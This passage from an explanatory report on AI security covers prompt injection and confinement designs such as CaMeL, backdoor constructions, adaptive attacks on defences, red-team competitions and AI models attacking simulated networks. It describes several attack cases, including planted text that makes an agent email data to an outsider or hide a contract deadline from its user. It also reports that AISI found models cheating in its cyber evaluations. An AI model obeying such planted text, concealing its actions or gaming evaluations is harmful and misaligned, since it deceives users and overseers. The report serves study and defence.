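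Google improved its testing in the same years, which could explain part of the decline. But it found about a thousand times fewer memory vulnerabilities per line in its Rust code than in its C and C++ code, and better testing alone is unlikely to account for that difference.

Rust lets programmers switch off some of the compiler's checks in code marked "unsafe", for example to control hardware directly. This code accounts for about two thirds of the vulnerabilities in the Rust ecosystem, according to a presentation from Lean (2026), the project behind a widely used proof-checking language. Memory safety also does not prevent logic errors, so a payment program written entirely in safe Rust can still send money to the wrong account.

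### What a proof covers

In formal verification, engineers write a precise specification of what a program should do, then prove mathematically that the program meets it for every input the specification covers. In 2009 a team in Australia completed such a proof for the seL4 kernel. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls what other programs can access. Verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At that rate, about 435 lines of code per person per year, a program of a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years.

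Verification took so much work that engineers verified only a few critical programs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of CompCert, a compiler for C. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for the processor, and an error in that translation can introduce a vulnerability even if the source code has been proved correct.

Language models have made proofs much easier to write. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that their tendency to make things up does little harm here, because a small, separately verified program checks the proof. If any step is invalid, the program rejects the proof and the model tries again. Microsoft is rewriting SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, in Rust and proving the code correct as its engineers write it. Lean quotes Son Ho, who works on the project: "We are verifying code faster than we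 can write it."

In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published proofs covering 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report, Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. It turned each test into a mathematical specification and wrote a proof, which the proof checker Rocq verified. The proofs concern the compiled machine code, so they do not depend on the compiler being correct. Where Claude found a bug, it fixed the code and proved the fixed version. Conventional testing had missed one bug, in an image decoder, that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

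The proofs show that the tested code will not crash under stated conditions, but they do not show that its output is correct. An image decoder that turned every photograph upside down could still pass. The proofs apply only to programs that do one thing at a time, on RISC-V processors, in a simplified model of the Linux operating system. Most phones and laptops use other processors, and someone would have to redo the proofs of the compiled code for those.

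Any assumption behind a proof can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a memory error found while testing a verified version of zlib, a compression library. The error was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code on which the program ran. The theorem about zlib was still true, because it did not cover the runtime. A buyer who hears that a product is "verified" therefore needs to know which property was proved and what the proof assumes about the software and hardware underneath.

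Even with AI, it makes sense to start with proofs that protect many users. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines as a relatively safe bet. Such proofs are now the strongest evidence against the view that patching is the only way to secure software.

### How secure parts form an insecure whole

In 2012 hackers took over journalist Mat Honan's Apple account and erased his phone, tablet and laptop. Amazon displayed the last four digits of customers' credit cards because it did not treat them as secret. Apple's telephone support accepted the same four digits, with a billing address, as proof of identity. The hackers got into Honan's Amazon account, read the digits and gave them to Apple. Each company's policy was safe only if other companies treated the digits the same way it did.

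A proof about one component relies on assumptions about its surroundings, and another component can break them. To prove a whole system secure, engineers must also prove that the components meet each other's assumptions. Ten components have 45 pairs to check and a hundred have 4,950, not counting failures that involve three or more components. Engineers keep this manageable by limiting how components may communicate, which is harder when the components use ordinary language.

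### Instructions and data in one stream

Databases once had a problem that looks much like prompt injection. A web shop might look up customers with the command "find the customer named '…'" and insert whatever a visitor types between the quotation marks. A visitor who types a closing quotation mark followed by another command can make the database run that command. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language used for database commands.

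The fix is a parameterised query. The shop sends the database the command with a gap in it, and the database works out the command's structure before it fills the gap with what the visitor typed, so it treats that text as a name, whatever it contains. Developers took a long time to adopt the fix widely, but SQL injection is now rare.

David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the NCSC in December 2025, that language models may never be able to separate commands from data as databases do. A language model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. Suppose a recruiter asks a model to score a CV in which the applicant has hidden an instruction to approve the application. The request and the hidden instruction are both text that affects the prediction. Developers can mark the CV as data and train the model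 to give the recruiter's words priority. This makes attacks harder, but the model has only learned to respect the marking, and nothing forces it to do so.

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, therefore recommends treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The article's design advice, borrowed from a discussion between two developers, is that a model reading text from someone should have no more privileges than that person. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do little more than the stranger could. David C adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

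The argument rests on how current models work, and the article says only that there is "a good chance" the problem will never go away. Nobody has proved that a model with a firm boundary between instructions and data is impossible. Even with such a boundary, whether a sentence counts as an instruction or as data would depend on what the user asked for. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Send the completed report to the address below." This is data if the user asked for a summary of the document, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. A web shop never needs to treat a customer's name as a command, but people often want an agent to act on what others have written. The agent must therefore work out what its user authorised, which labelling the text as instructions or data cannot fully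 determine.

### Designs that confine a deceived model

The strongest reply is to assume that attackers will sometimes deceive the model and to limit what they gain. CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, separates reading untrusted text from deciding what to do. When a user asks an agent to pay the plumber's invoice that arrived this week, CaMeL works roughly as follows.

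1. A "privileged" language model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the plumber's message, extracts the sum and the account number, and pays.
2. A conventional program, the interpreter, runs these steps and fetches the email.
3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the email and returns the sum and the account number. It has no access to any tools.
4. The interpreter records that both values came from an email and checks the payment against a security policy before making it.

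An attacker might hide text in the email telling the agent to forward the whole inbox. The instruction has no effect because the program contains no forwarding step and the model that reads the email cannot add one. *From Models to Services* (2026) points out that this guarantee does not depend on the model resisting the attack. Developers can also build such a system around a model they rent from someone else.

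However, separation alone would not stop a false invoice, because the program would run exactly as written and pay the fraudster. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that this is why CaMeL also tracks where each value came from. A policy could block payments to an account number taken from an email unless the user has paid that account before. Somebody has to write these policies, and this one would also block payment to a genuine plumber who had changed banks.

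Such tracking is still more precise than a sandbox, which restricts an agent to certain programs or connections. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox permits outgoing email, a deceived agent can send confidential data in a plausible-looking message. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before any tool runs, which is feasible because CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python without open-ended loops. The check also considers runs that cannot occur, so it sometimes blocks a safe plan, just as a memory-safe language sometimes rejects a safe program.

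The main drawback is that an agent built this way is less useful, because it cannot perform a task whose steps depend on untrusted text, such as "read the organiser's email and do whatever it says to register me". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss on 112 professional tasks in which a lead agent delegates work to four others. With CaMeL protecting each agent, the share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models may therefore lose less, although five models are a small sample.

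The same researchers show that secure agents can form an insecure system. They set up three agents, each using CaMeL. One read a database, one sent messages and one coordinated the other two. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside address as well. The database agent and the coordinator handled the planted text as data and kept to their plans. But the coordinator included the text in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's privileged model read the planted text as an instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the outside address.

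Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that if a system has at least two such agents and any untrusted source, and the agents can freely pass on what they receive, some user request will let untrusted data change the system's plan. In their tests, such failures occurred in only 0.2% of attacks. They propose sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels, much as a parameterised query separates code from data. This stopped every attack in their tests but lowered usefulness by another 3.2 points. An attacker can still influence which of the planned steps the system takes.

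Boundaries can also break over time. Chang and colleagues describe an assistant that stores a malicious rule from an untrusted document in its long-term memory. In a later session, the assistant can treat the rule as trusted guidance, so it also needs controls on what it may remember.

Many organisations use simpler rules instead. The developer Simon Willison warns against the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Meta advises that an agent should have at most two of the three unless a person approves its actions. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a talk by the security researcher Ariel Fogel, who considers such rules helpful but incomplete because some attacks need only two. Fogel also warned that lists of approved commands had made some attacks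 easier because they already included the commands the attacker needed.

### Inputs built to mislead

Language models, like other kinds of machine learning, are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed so that a model gets them wrong. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Researchers described adversarial examples for image classifiers in 2013.

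A simplified calculation shows why tiny changes can have large effects. Suppose a model multiplies each of *n* input numbers by a weight of size *w* and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every input by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by *n*ε*w*. Random changes of the same size largely cancel out, typically shifting the total by about √*n* ε*w*. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so the attacker's changes have nearly 390 times the effect of random ones. Real networks are more complicated, but an attacker with a copy of one can calculate how its output responds to each input number.

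Greater skill does not automatically remove the problem. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the AI safety research group FAR.AI describes training a program to exploit KataGo, which plays the board game Go. The program was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, yet it beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 97% of games. Go is a demanding test because Go programs are trained specifically to beat opponents.

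Certified defences can guarantee that no change below a given size will alter a model's answer. One method runs the model on many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. By early 2023 a leading certified method, DensePure, could guarantee the right answer for 77.8% of test images against very small changes, but for only 54.6% against changes three times as large. The best ordinary classifier was right on 91.0% of images when not under attack. The guarantees are also hard to extend to text, because adding a single "not" is a small change that should alter the answer.

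### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is a weakness that someone plants deliberately, unlike the unintended weaknesses that adversarial examples exploit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can make a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves the loan. The company could sell this service to applicants.

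Their first construction works with any model and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a hidden rule that changes the decision when certain digits of the application form a valid signature. A tester who can only submit applications and read the decisions would have to forge a signature to trigger the rule even once. But a tester who can look inside the model may notice the rule.

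The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the complete model and its training data. Some training methods begin by drawing random numbers. The company substitutes numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern, then trains the model honestly. To distinguish these numbers from random ones, the tester would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve.

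This result depends on that widely held but unproved belief, and on the tester having limited computing power. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, unlike those of large pre-trained models. A later construction extends to language models but relies on a form of code scrambling that is far too slow to use. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) raise a more damaging objection in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. In one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key can efficiently find altered inputs that work even better than the company's, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power.

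Their construction avoids this problem and works for some deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random table that compresses *n* input numbers into *m*, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The trainer can then turn any input into a different one for which the network gives almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can do this efficiently. The chance of detecting the tampering depends on √(*m*/*n*), which is 0.1 when *n* is 10,000 and *m* is 100. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a tester given an equal mix of clean and tampered models would then guess right at most 55% of the time, even with unlimited computing power. Large language models do not normally begin with a fixed random layer, so the result does not directly apply to them.

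Attackers who can only slip bad examples into the training data have less power. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers backdoors that reach a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training can teach the model to recognise the secret trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. An attacker cannot use this method to plant a trigger that is too hard to learn. However, it is difficult for the defender to get examples of the trigger before an attack.

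Defenders may also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. Instead of asking for *x* + *y* directly, a user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two answers. Each question has about a 15% chance of hitting an error, so all three answers are right more than half the time. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result. The paper proves that similar methods work for models if the correct answers follow certain simple patterns, such as a nearly linear relationship. Nobody has shown that the answers people want from a language model follow such patterns.

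### Checking an AI system's integrity

A buyer can easily check that a model file is the one its maker published by comparing digital fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the whole file, and it changes if anyone alters a single weight. This detects tampering after publication but not during training. Tests on typical cases can measure accuracy but are unlikely to include the rare input that triggers a backdoor. Inspecting the weights has limits too. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* observes that a network's weights are already completely visible but hard to understand. The backdoor proofs show that for some networks, even a much better understanding would not be enough to detect a backdoor.

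A customer could also check how the maker trained the model. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a scheme in which the maker proves mathematically that it ran an agreed procedure on agreed data, using random numbers it did not choose. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. The customer must also be able to specify the procedure, which a bank that hires an AI company for its expertise usually cannot do.

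Confinement only partly protects against tampering during training. CaMeL protects its privileged model from untrusted text, but if someone tampered with that model in training, it could write a harmful plan in response to an innocent request. The interpreter would still enforce its policies, so it could stop a forbidden payment even if the tampered model had planned it.

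## Laboratory tests of AI systems as targets and as attackers

Nobody has been able to prove that a current language model will resist instructions planted in the text it reads. Researchers therefore have to test agents that depend on this resistance by attacking them and counting how often the attacks succeed. They also test models as attackers against simulated company networks.

### How a prompt-injection test works

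*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test bed that researchers still use widely. It simulates an office, a workplace chat, a travel agency and an online bank, each with data that an agent can read and change. The agent has ordinary tasks, and an attacker has separate goals. In the bank, one of the 16 tasks is to pay a bill stored in a file, and one of the attacker's nine goals is to get as much money as possible sent to their own account. Pairing every task with every goal gives 144 test cases for the bank and 629 for all four settings.

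In each case, the attacker's text is somewhere the agent will read it, such as in the bill. After the agent finishes, a conventional program inspects the simulated bank to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether any money went to the attacker. A language model could judge the outcome with less preparation, but the planted text might deceive it too.

The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. It means little unless researchers also report how many of the user's tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack, because an agent that refused every request would have an attack success rate of 0% but be useless.

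In 2024 the best models completed less than 66% of AgentDojo's tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded in less than 25% of cases against the best agents, and in 8% when a separate program screened for injections. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after accepting the injected instructions. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect a model's lack of capability. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that AgentDojo has since grown to over 900 pairings of tasks and goals.

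### Attackers who adapt

Many developers have tested their defences only against attacks that others had already written. A real attacker who fails will change the text and try again. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences with attacks that adapt in this way. Some of the defences are meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its maker's rules.

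In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes a text, tries it on the defended model, scores the result and uses the score to write the next text. The researchers also held an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences are meant to keep the model's attention on the user's request, one by marking the text it should trust and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted text. Attack success rates against these two rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. Against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Of four programs that screen for malicious text, the most resistant still let 71% of the attacks through.

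Keeping a defence secret didn't help much. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and looks for suspicious similarities between the two runs. It failed against 76% of attacks designed without any knowledge of it, and against 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

On a selected subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. A defence can therefore survive an automated test and still fail when many people try to break it. Because the comparison is between one search method and hundreds of people, it does not show that a typical person is a better attacker than the program.

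Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a great deal of computing power and, in some tests, let them see how confident the screening program was. They tested whether anyone could break each defence, and did not measure what doing so would cost a criminal. They still consider screening programs useful against unsophisticated attacks. All 12 defences try to instruct the model, train it or detect the attack. None confines a deceived model as CaMeL does, so the result supports confinement more than it counts against it.

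These tests are better at showing that a defence fails than that it works. One successful attack proves that the defence can be broken, but even after a thousand failed attacks, the testers may have missed one that would succeed.

### A public competition

Public competitions bring in more attackers than any one laboratory employs. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in red-teaming (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses), ran one with 22 models in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how participants could attack an agent by chatting with it or by planting text for it to read.

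A later Gray Swan competition focused on planted text. Its sponsors included leading AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648, or roughly 3%, succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Companies have since replaced both models, so the figures are most useful for showing how widely models differ.

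To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user receives a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. The agent's full record of actions would reveal what happened, but such records are long and few users would read them closely.

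Some kinds of attack worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies, which suggests that the models share weaknesses. Capability was only weakly related to resistance to attack, so buying a more capable model is not a reliable way to get a more secure one.

The attackers could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas a criminal would often have to guess. But they had only one chance to influence the agent in each conversation. Most of the models ran without the step-by-step reasoning they can use in normal service. Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks like these and say they do not measure how often attacks happen in the real world.

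### Why a low success rate can be high enough

If an attack succeeds 0.5% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |

Limiting the number of attempts can help as much as improving the model. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who gets 10 tries has a 4.9% chance of succeeding at least once, the same as one who gets 100 tries against a model ten times as resistant. An email provider can therefore reduce the risk by blocking a sender after a few suspicious messages, although attackers can change addresses or practise on their own copy of the agent.

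Real attempts are not fully independent. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time in one of 20 scenarios and never in the others. The average is still 0.5%, but an attacker who can reach only one randomly chosen scenario has at most a 5% chance of success, however often they try. The competition showed some of this pattern, since nobody found a successful attack for certain combinations of model and scenario. However, total successes against each model kept rising roughly in line with total attempts, so the participants as a group were not running out of attacks. The 99% figure is more realistic for a criminal who can choose among thousands of users than for one who wants to deceive a particular person's agent.

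### More attacks, weaker defence

Developers run an automated attacker against an agent, keep every text that works, and retrain the agent to ignore such texts. More successful attacks seem likely to make better training material.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model on a larger collection of successful attacks can protect it less against new attack methods than training it on a smaller one. The researchers ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods not used in the training. The copy trained on PISmith's attacks followed the attacker in 47.5% of tasks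 under the method that worked best against it, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks under the method that worked best against that copy.

These percentages come from only 40 tasks. The researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already worked against the unprotected model, as Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* points out, so the rates would probably be lower on ordinary tasks. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and with a second way of retraining, in which the model imitates its own behaviour on clean data. They also tried attacks from their own tool, part of a system called PIPETTE. The worst results, in hijacked tasks out of 40, were as follows:

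| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but two of those differences are only one or two tasks. Even the gap between 19 and 11 is inconclusive. If the two collections were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 6% to 11% of the time, according to simple statistical tests that treat the results as independent. It is safer to conclude that collecting more successful attacks does not reliably improve the defence.

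He and colleagues suspect that the tools keep rewording a few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. Both tools reward variety, but they measure it by differences in wording, so an attacker can earn the reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PIPETTE instead uses a language model to describe how each successful attack diverts the agent, breaks these descriptions into basic techniques, and gives an extra reward for an attack that the known techniques do not explain. Its collection for Qwen3-4B was the largest, at 8,299 attacks, and produced the strongest defence, so size did no harm when the attacks were varied. *AutoPI* (2026) likewise argues that a good attack tool should find many different techniques as well as succeed often.

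Retraining by imitation looks safer in the table, but it also made the agents worse at ordinary tasks. Llama-8B completed 40% of these tasks without any defence, but only 15% or 16% after imitation training on RL-Hammer's or PISmith's attacks. Some of the apparent security may come from agents giving up too easily.

The complete PIPETTE system tries to avoid this by training the agent to check whether the text it has read contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request before it acts. Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks with this protection and 62% without it. Fixed attacks succeeded against the two small models less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that could revise their text about 250 times succeeded in 0% to 10% of the 40 hard tasks, depending on the model and the attack method. On one larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, the protection reduced the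 most effective attack's successes from 37 to 4.

He and colleagues also tested CaMeL on Qwen3-4B with fixed attacks. On average, 1.7% of the attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 37% of its users' tasks while under attack. With PIPETTE, 0.5% of the attacks succeeded and the agent completed 58% of the tasks. In this test, PIPETTE's approach of training the model looks better than CaMeL's approach of confining it. But CaMeL's protection is meant to hold even when an attack deceives the model, while PIPETTE's depends on the model recognising attacks it has never seen.

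Stronger attackers would probably do better against PIPETTE. In the same study, attacks on Meta-SecAlign succeeded at most 12.5% of the time, whereas Nasr and colleagues had achieved a 96% success rate against that defence. The two studies used different tasks and set-ups, but the attacker in the PIPETTE study was also a small model with no instructions on how to defeat this particular defence. He and colleagues acknowledge that a larger budget could raise the success rate.

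### What AI companies report

A company's own security figure is useful only if buyers know which kind of attack it covers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests measure whether a user can talk the model into helping with an attack, not whether a stranger's email can take over an honest user's agent. A model could do well on one and badly on the other. It should refuse a criminal's request, but an agent that finds planted text in an email still has to finish the user's task.

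The figure also comes from OpenAI's own set of requests. The company says it uses internal and external testers and repeats attacks found earlier to make sure the model now resists them. Repeating known attacks is sensible, but adaptive attackers have often defeated systems that resisted them.

Some companies now rely on outside testers for prompt injection. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection uses Gray Swan's competition scenarios, which cover theft of private data, destruction of data and unintended payments. Gray Swan repeated the competition several times between late 2025 and August 2026. Repetition matters because companies can train on past attacks, so an old set of attacks soon becomes too easy a test. Reflection and other companies are also sponsoring a three-week contest with prizes for attacks on complete agents as customers would use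 them. This tests a product better than attacking the bare model does, since a product may have filters and permission checks around the model.

A buyer comparing two agents would need to know how many attempts each attacker had, whether the attacker knew the defence, and how many ordinary tasks the protected agent still completed. An attack success rate of 1% after one attempt can be worse than a rate of 10% after 250 attempts.

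### AI as attacker: from a weak network to a hardened one

AISI tests how well AI models can attack simulated computer networks, which it calls cyber ranges. These networks have weaknesses that an attacker can exploit in sequence. The model gets a goal and a set of tools, then works without human help. According to AISI, the ranges have lacked active defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm.

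One range, The Last Ones, simulates a small and weakly defended company. Reaching the final goal takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours of work for a human professional. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to reach it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. The best earlier model averaged 16 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second to finish, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported.

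A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

AISI responded by building harder ranges. It spent five months on the hardest, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. A security firm helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run.

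| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |

The models started without login details and had to gain administrator control of the research part of the network. They formed hypotheses about how the systems worked, ran experiments and built their own tools, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. The fastest run cost about $50.

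### How far the Zero Energy result reaches

A setup error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI described this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise", according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether the models could have got in from outside. It is still relevant to real attacks, because criminals often get initial access by other means, such as a stolen password, and real networks contain setup errors too.

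The models also faced no human or AI defenders who could watch for intruders or cut off a machine that behaved strangely, although automated protection ran on the computers. During a 15-hour run, an alert security team would have had many chances to intervene. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest patches. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment. Some of these differences made the task easier, but old equipment and careless users might have given the models more ways in.

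Finally, AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with attacks. That is reasonable in a capability test, because a refusal could be mistaken for a lack of skill. A criminal using the public version would first have to get around the safeguards and OpenAI's monitoring.

Within these limits, the test is good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into Zero Energy. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, at the 95% confidence level, that its true success rate on this network is at least about 78%. But because all 12 runs took place on the same network, they are very weak evidence about what share of real companies the model could break into. To estimate that share, AISI would need to test many networks that resemble those of real companies.

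Tests elsewhere suggest that GPT-6 Astra still failed against the strongest targets. The security company Irregular tested it on real software and hardware and reported the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Its success rate was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

A model may fail such a test because of its token limit as much as its ability. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used about 73 million tokens. Earlier in the year, AISI capped models at 2.5 million tokens when it estimated how fast their attacking ability was growing. It has since found that higher limits change both the measured ability and the apparent speed of progress.

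Models can also reach a goal by cheating, which makes the score misleading. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore need to read what the model did as well as check whether it reached the goal.

### From capability to attacks on real organisations

AISI bases its growth estimates on the length of the tasks that a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. That raises the estimated yearly growth in task length from about 2.8-fold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

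These results are some of the clearest evidence that the threat is growing quickly, but they leave out defenders, who can use the same models. In 2026, AISI used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform. AI makes a company safer if it helps the company find and fix a weakness before an attacker finds it. But the company needs staff to act on what the model finds, and cheaper testing does not remove the economic reasons for neglecting security.

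The low price of a run matters even if most real attacks fail. If only one company network in 50 had a weakness that GPT-6.2 Astra could exploit from a similar starting position, an attacker paying $168 a run would spend about $8,400 for each network compromised. That excludes the cost of getting initial access, avoiding the model's safeguards and escaping detection, which could easily be higher than the cost of running the model. The one in 50 is an assumption, and no laboratory test has so far established the true figure.

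Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, drew a similarly limited conclusion from Zero Energy. He warned that it does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But Help Net Security reports that he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the weak security the NCSC commonly finds. The simulated network may have been better protected than many real ones.

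Safeguards on commercial models may prevent misuse for only a limited time. Haigh expects models with freely downloadable weights to reach similar attacking ability during 2027, because they have lagged the leading models by four to six months. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's monitoring and can try to train away its refusals. Whether criminals then attack more organisations will depend on what they can earn and how well their targets are defended. Some recorded attacks have already involved AI assistance.

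## Experiments on how people are persuaded, steered and deceived

An attacker does not always need to break into a computer, because the person using it may hand over the money or the password. In controlled experiments, researchers have measured how much AI can influence people.

The evidence differs for open persuasion, covert steering and fraud. In open persuasion, an AI system argues for a position and the listener can see that it is arguing. In covert steering, an assistant appears to serve its user but pursues someone else's aim. In fraud, the sender of a message lies about their identity or the message's purpose.

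### Open persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* and later published in *Science*. They paid 76,977 British adults to chat with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the model's position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

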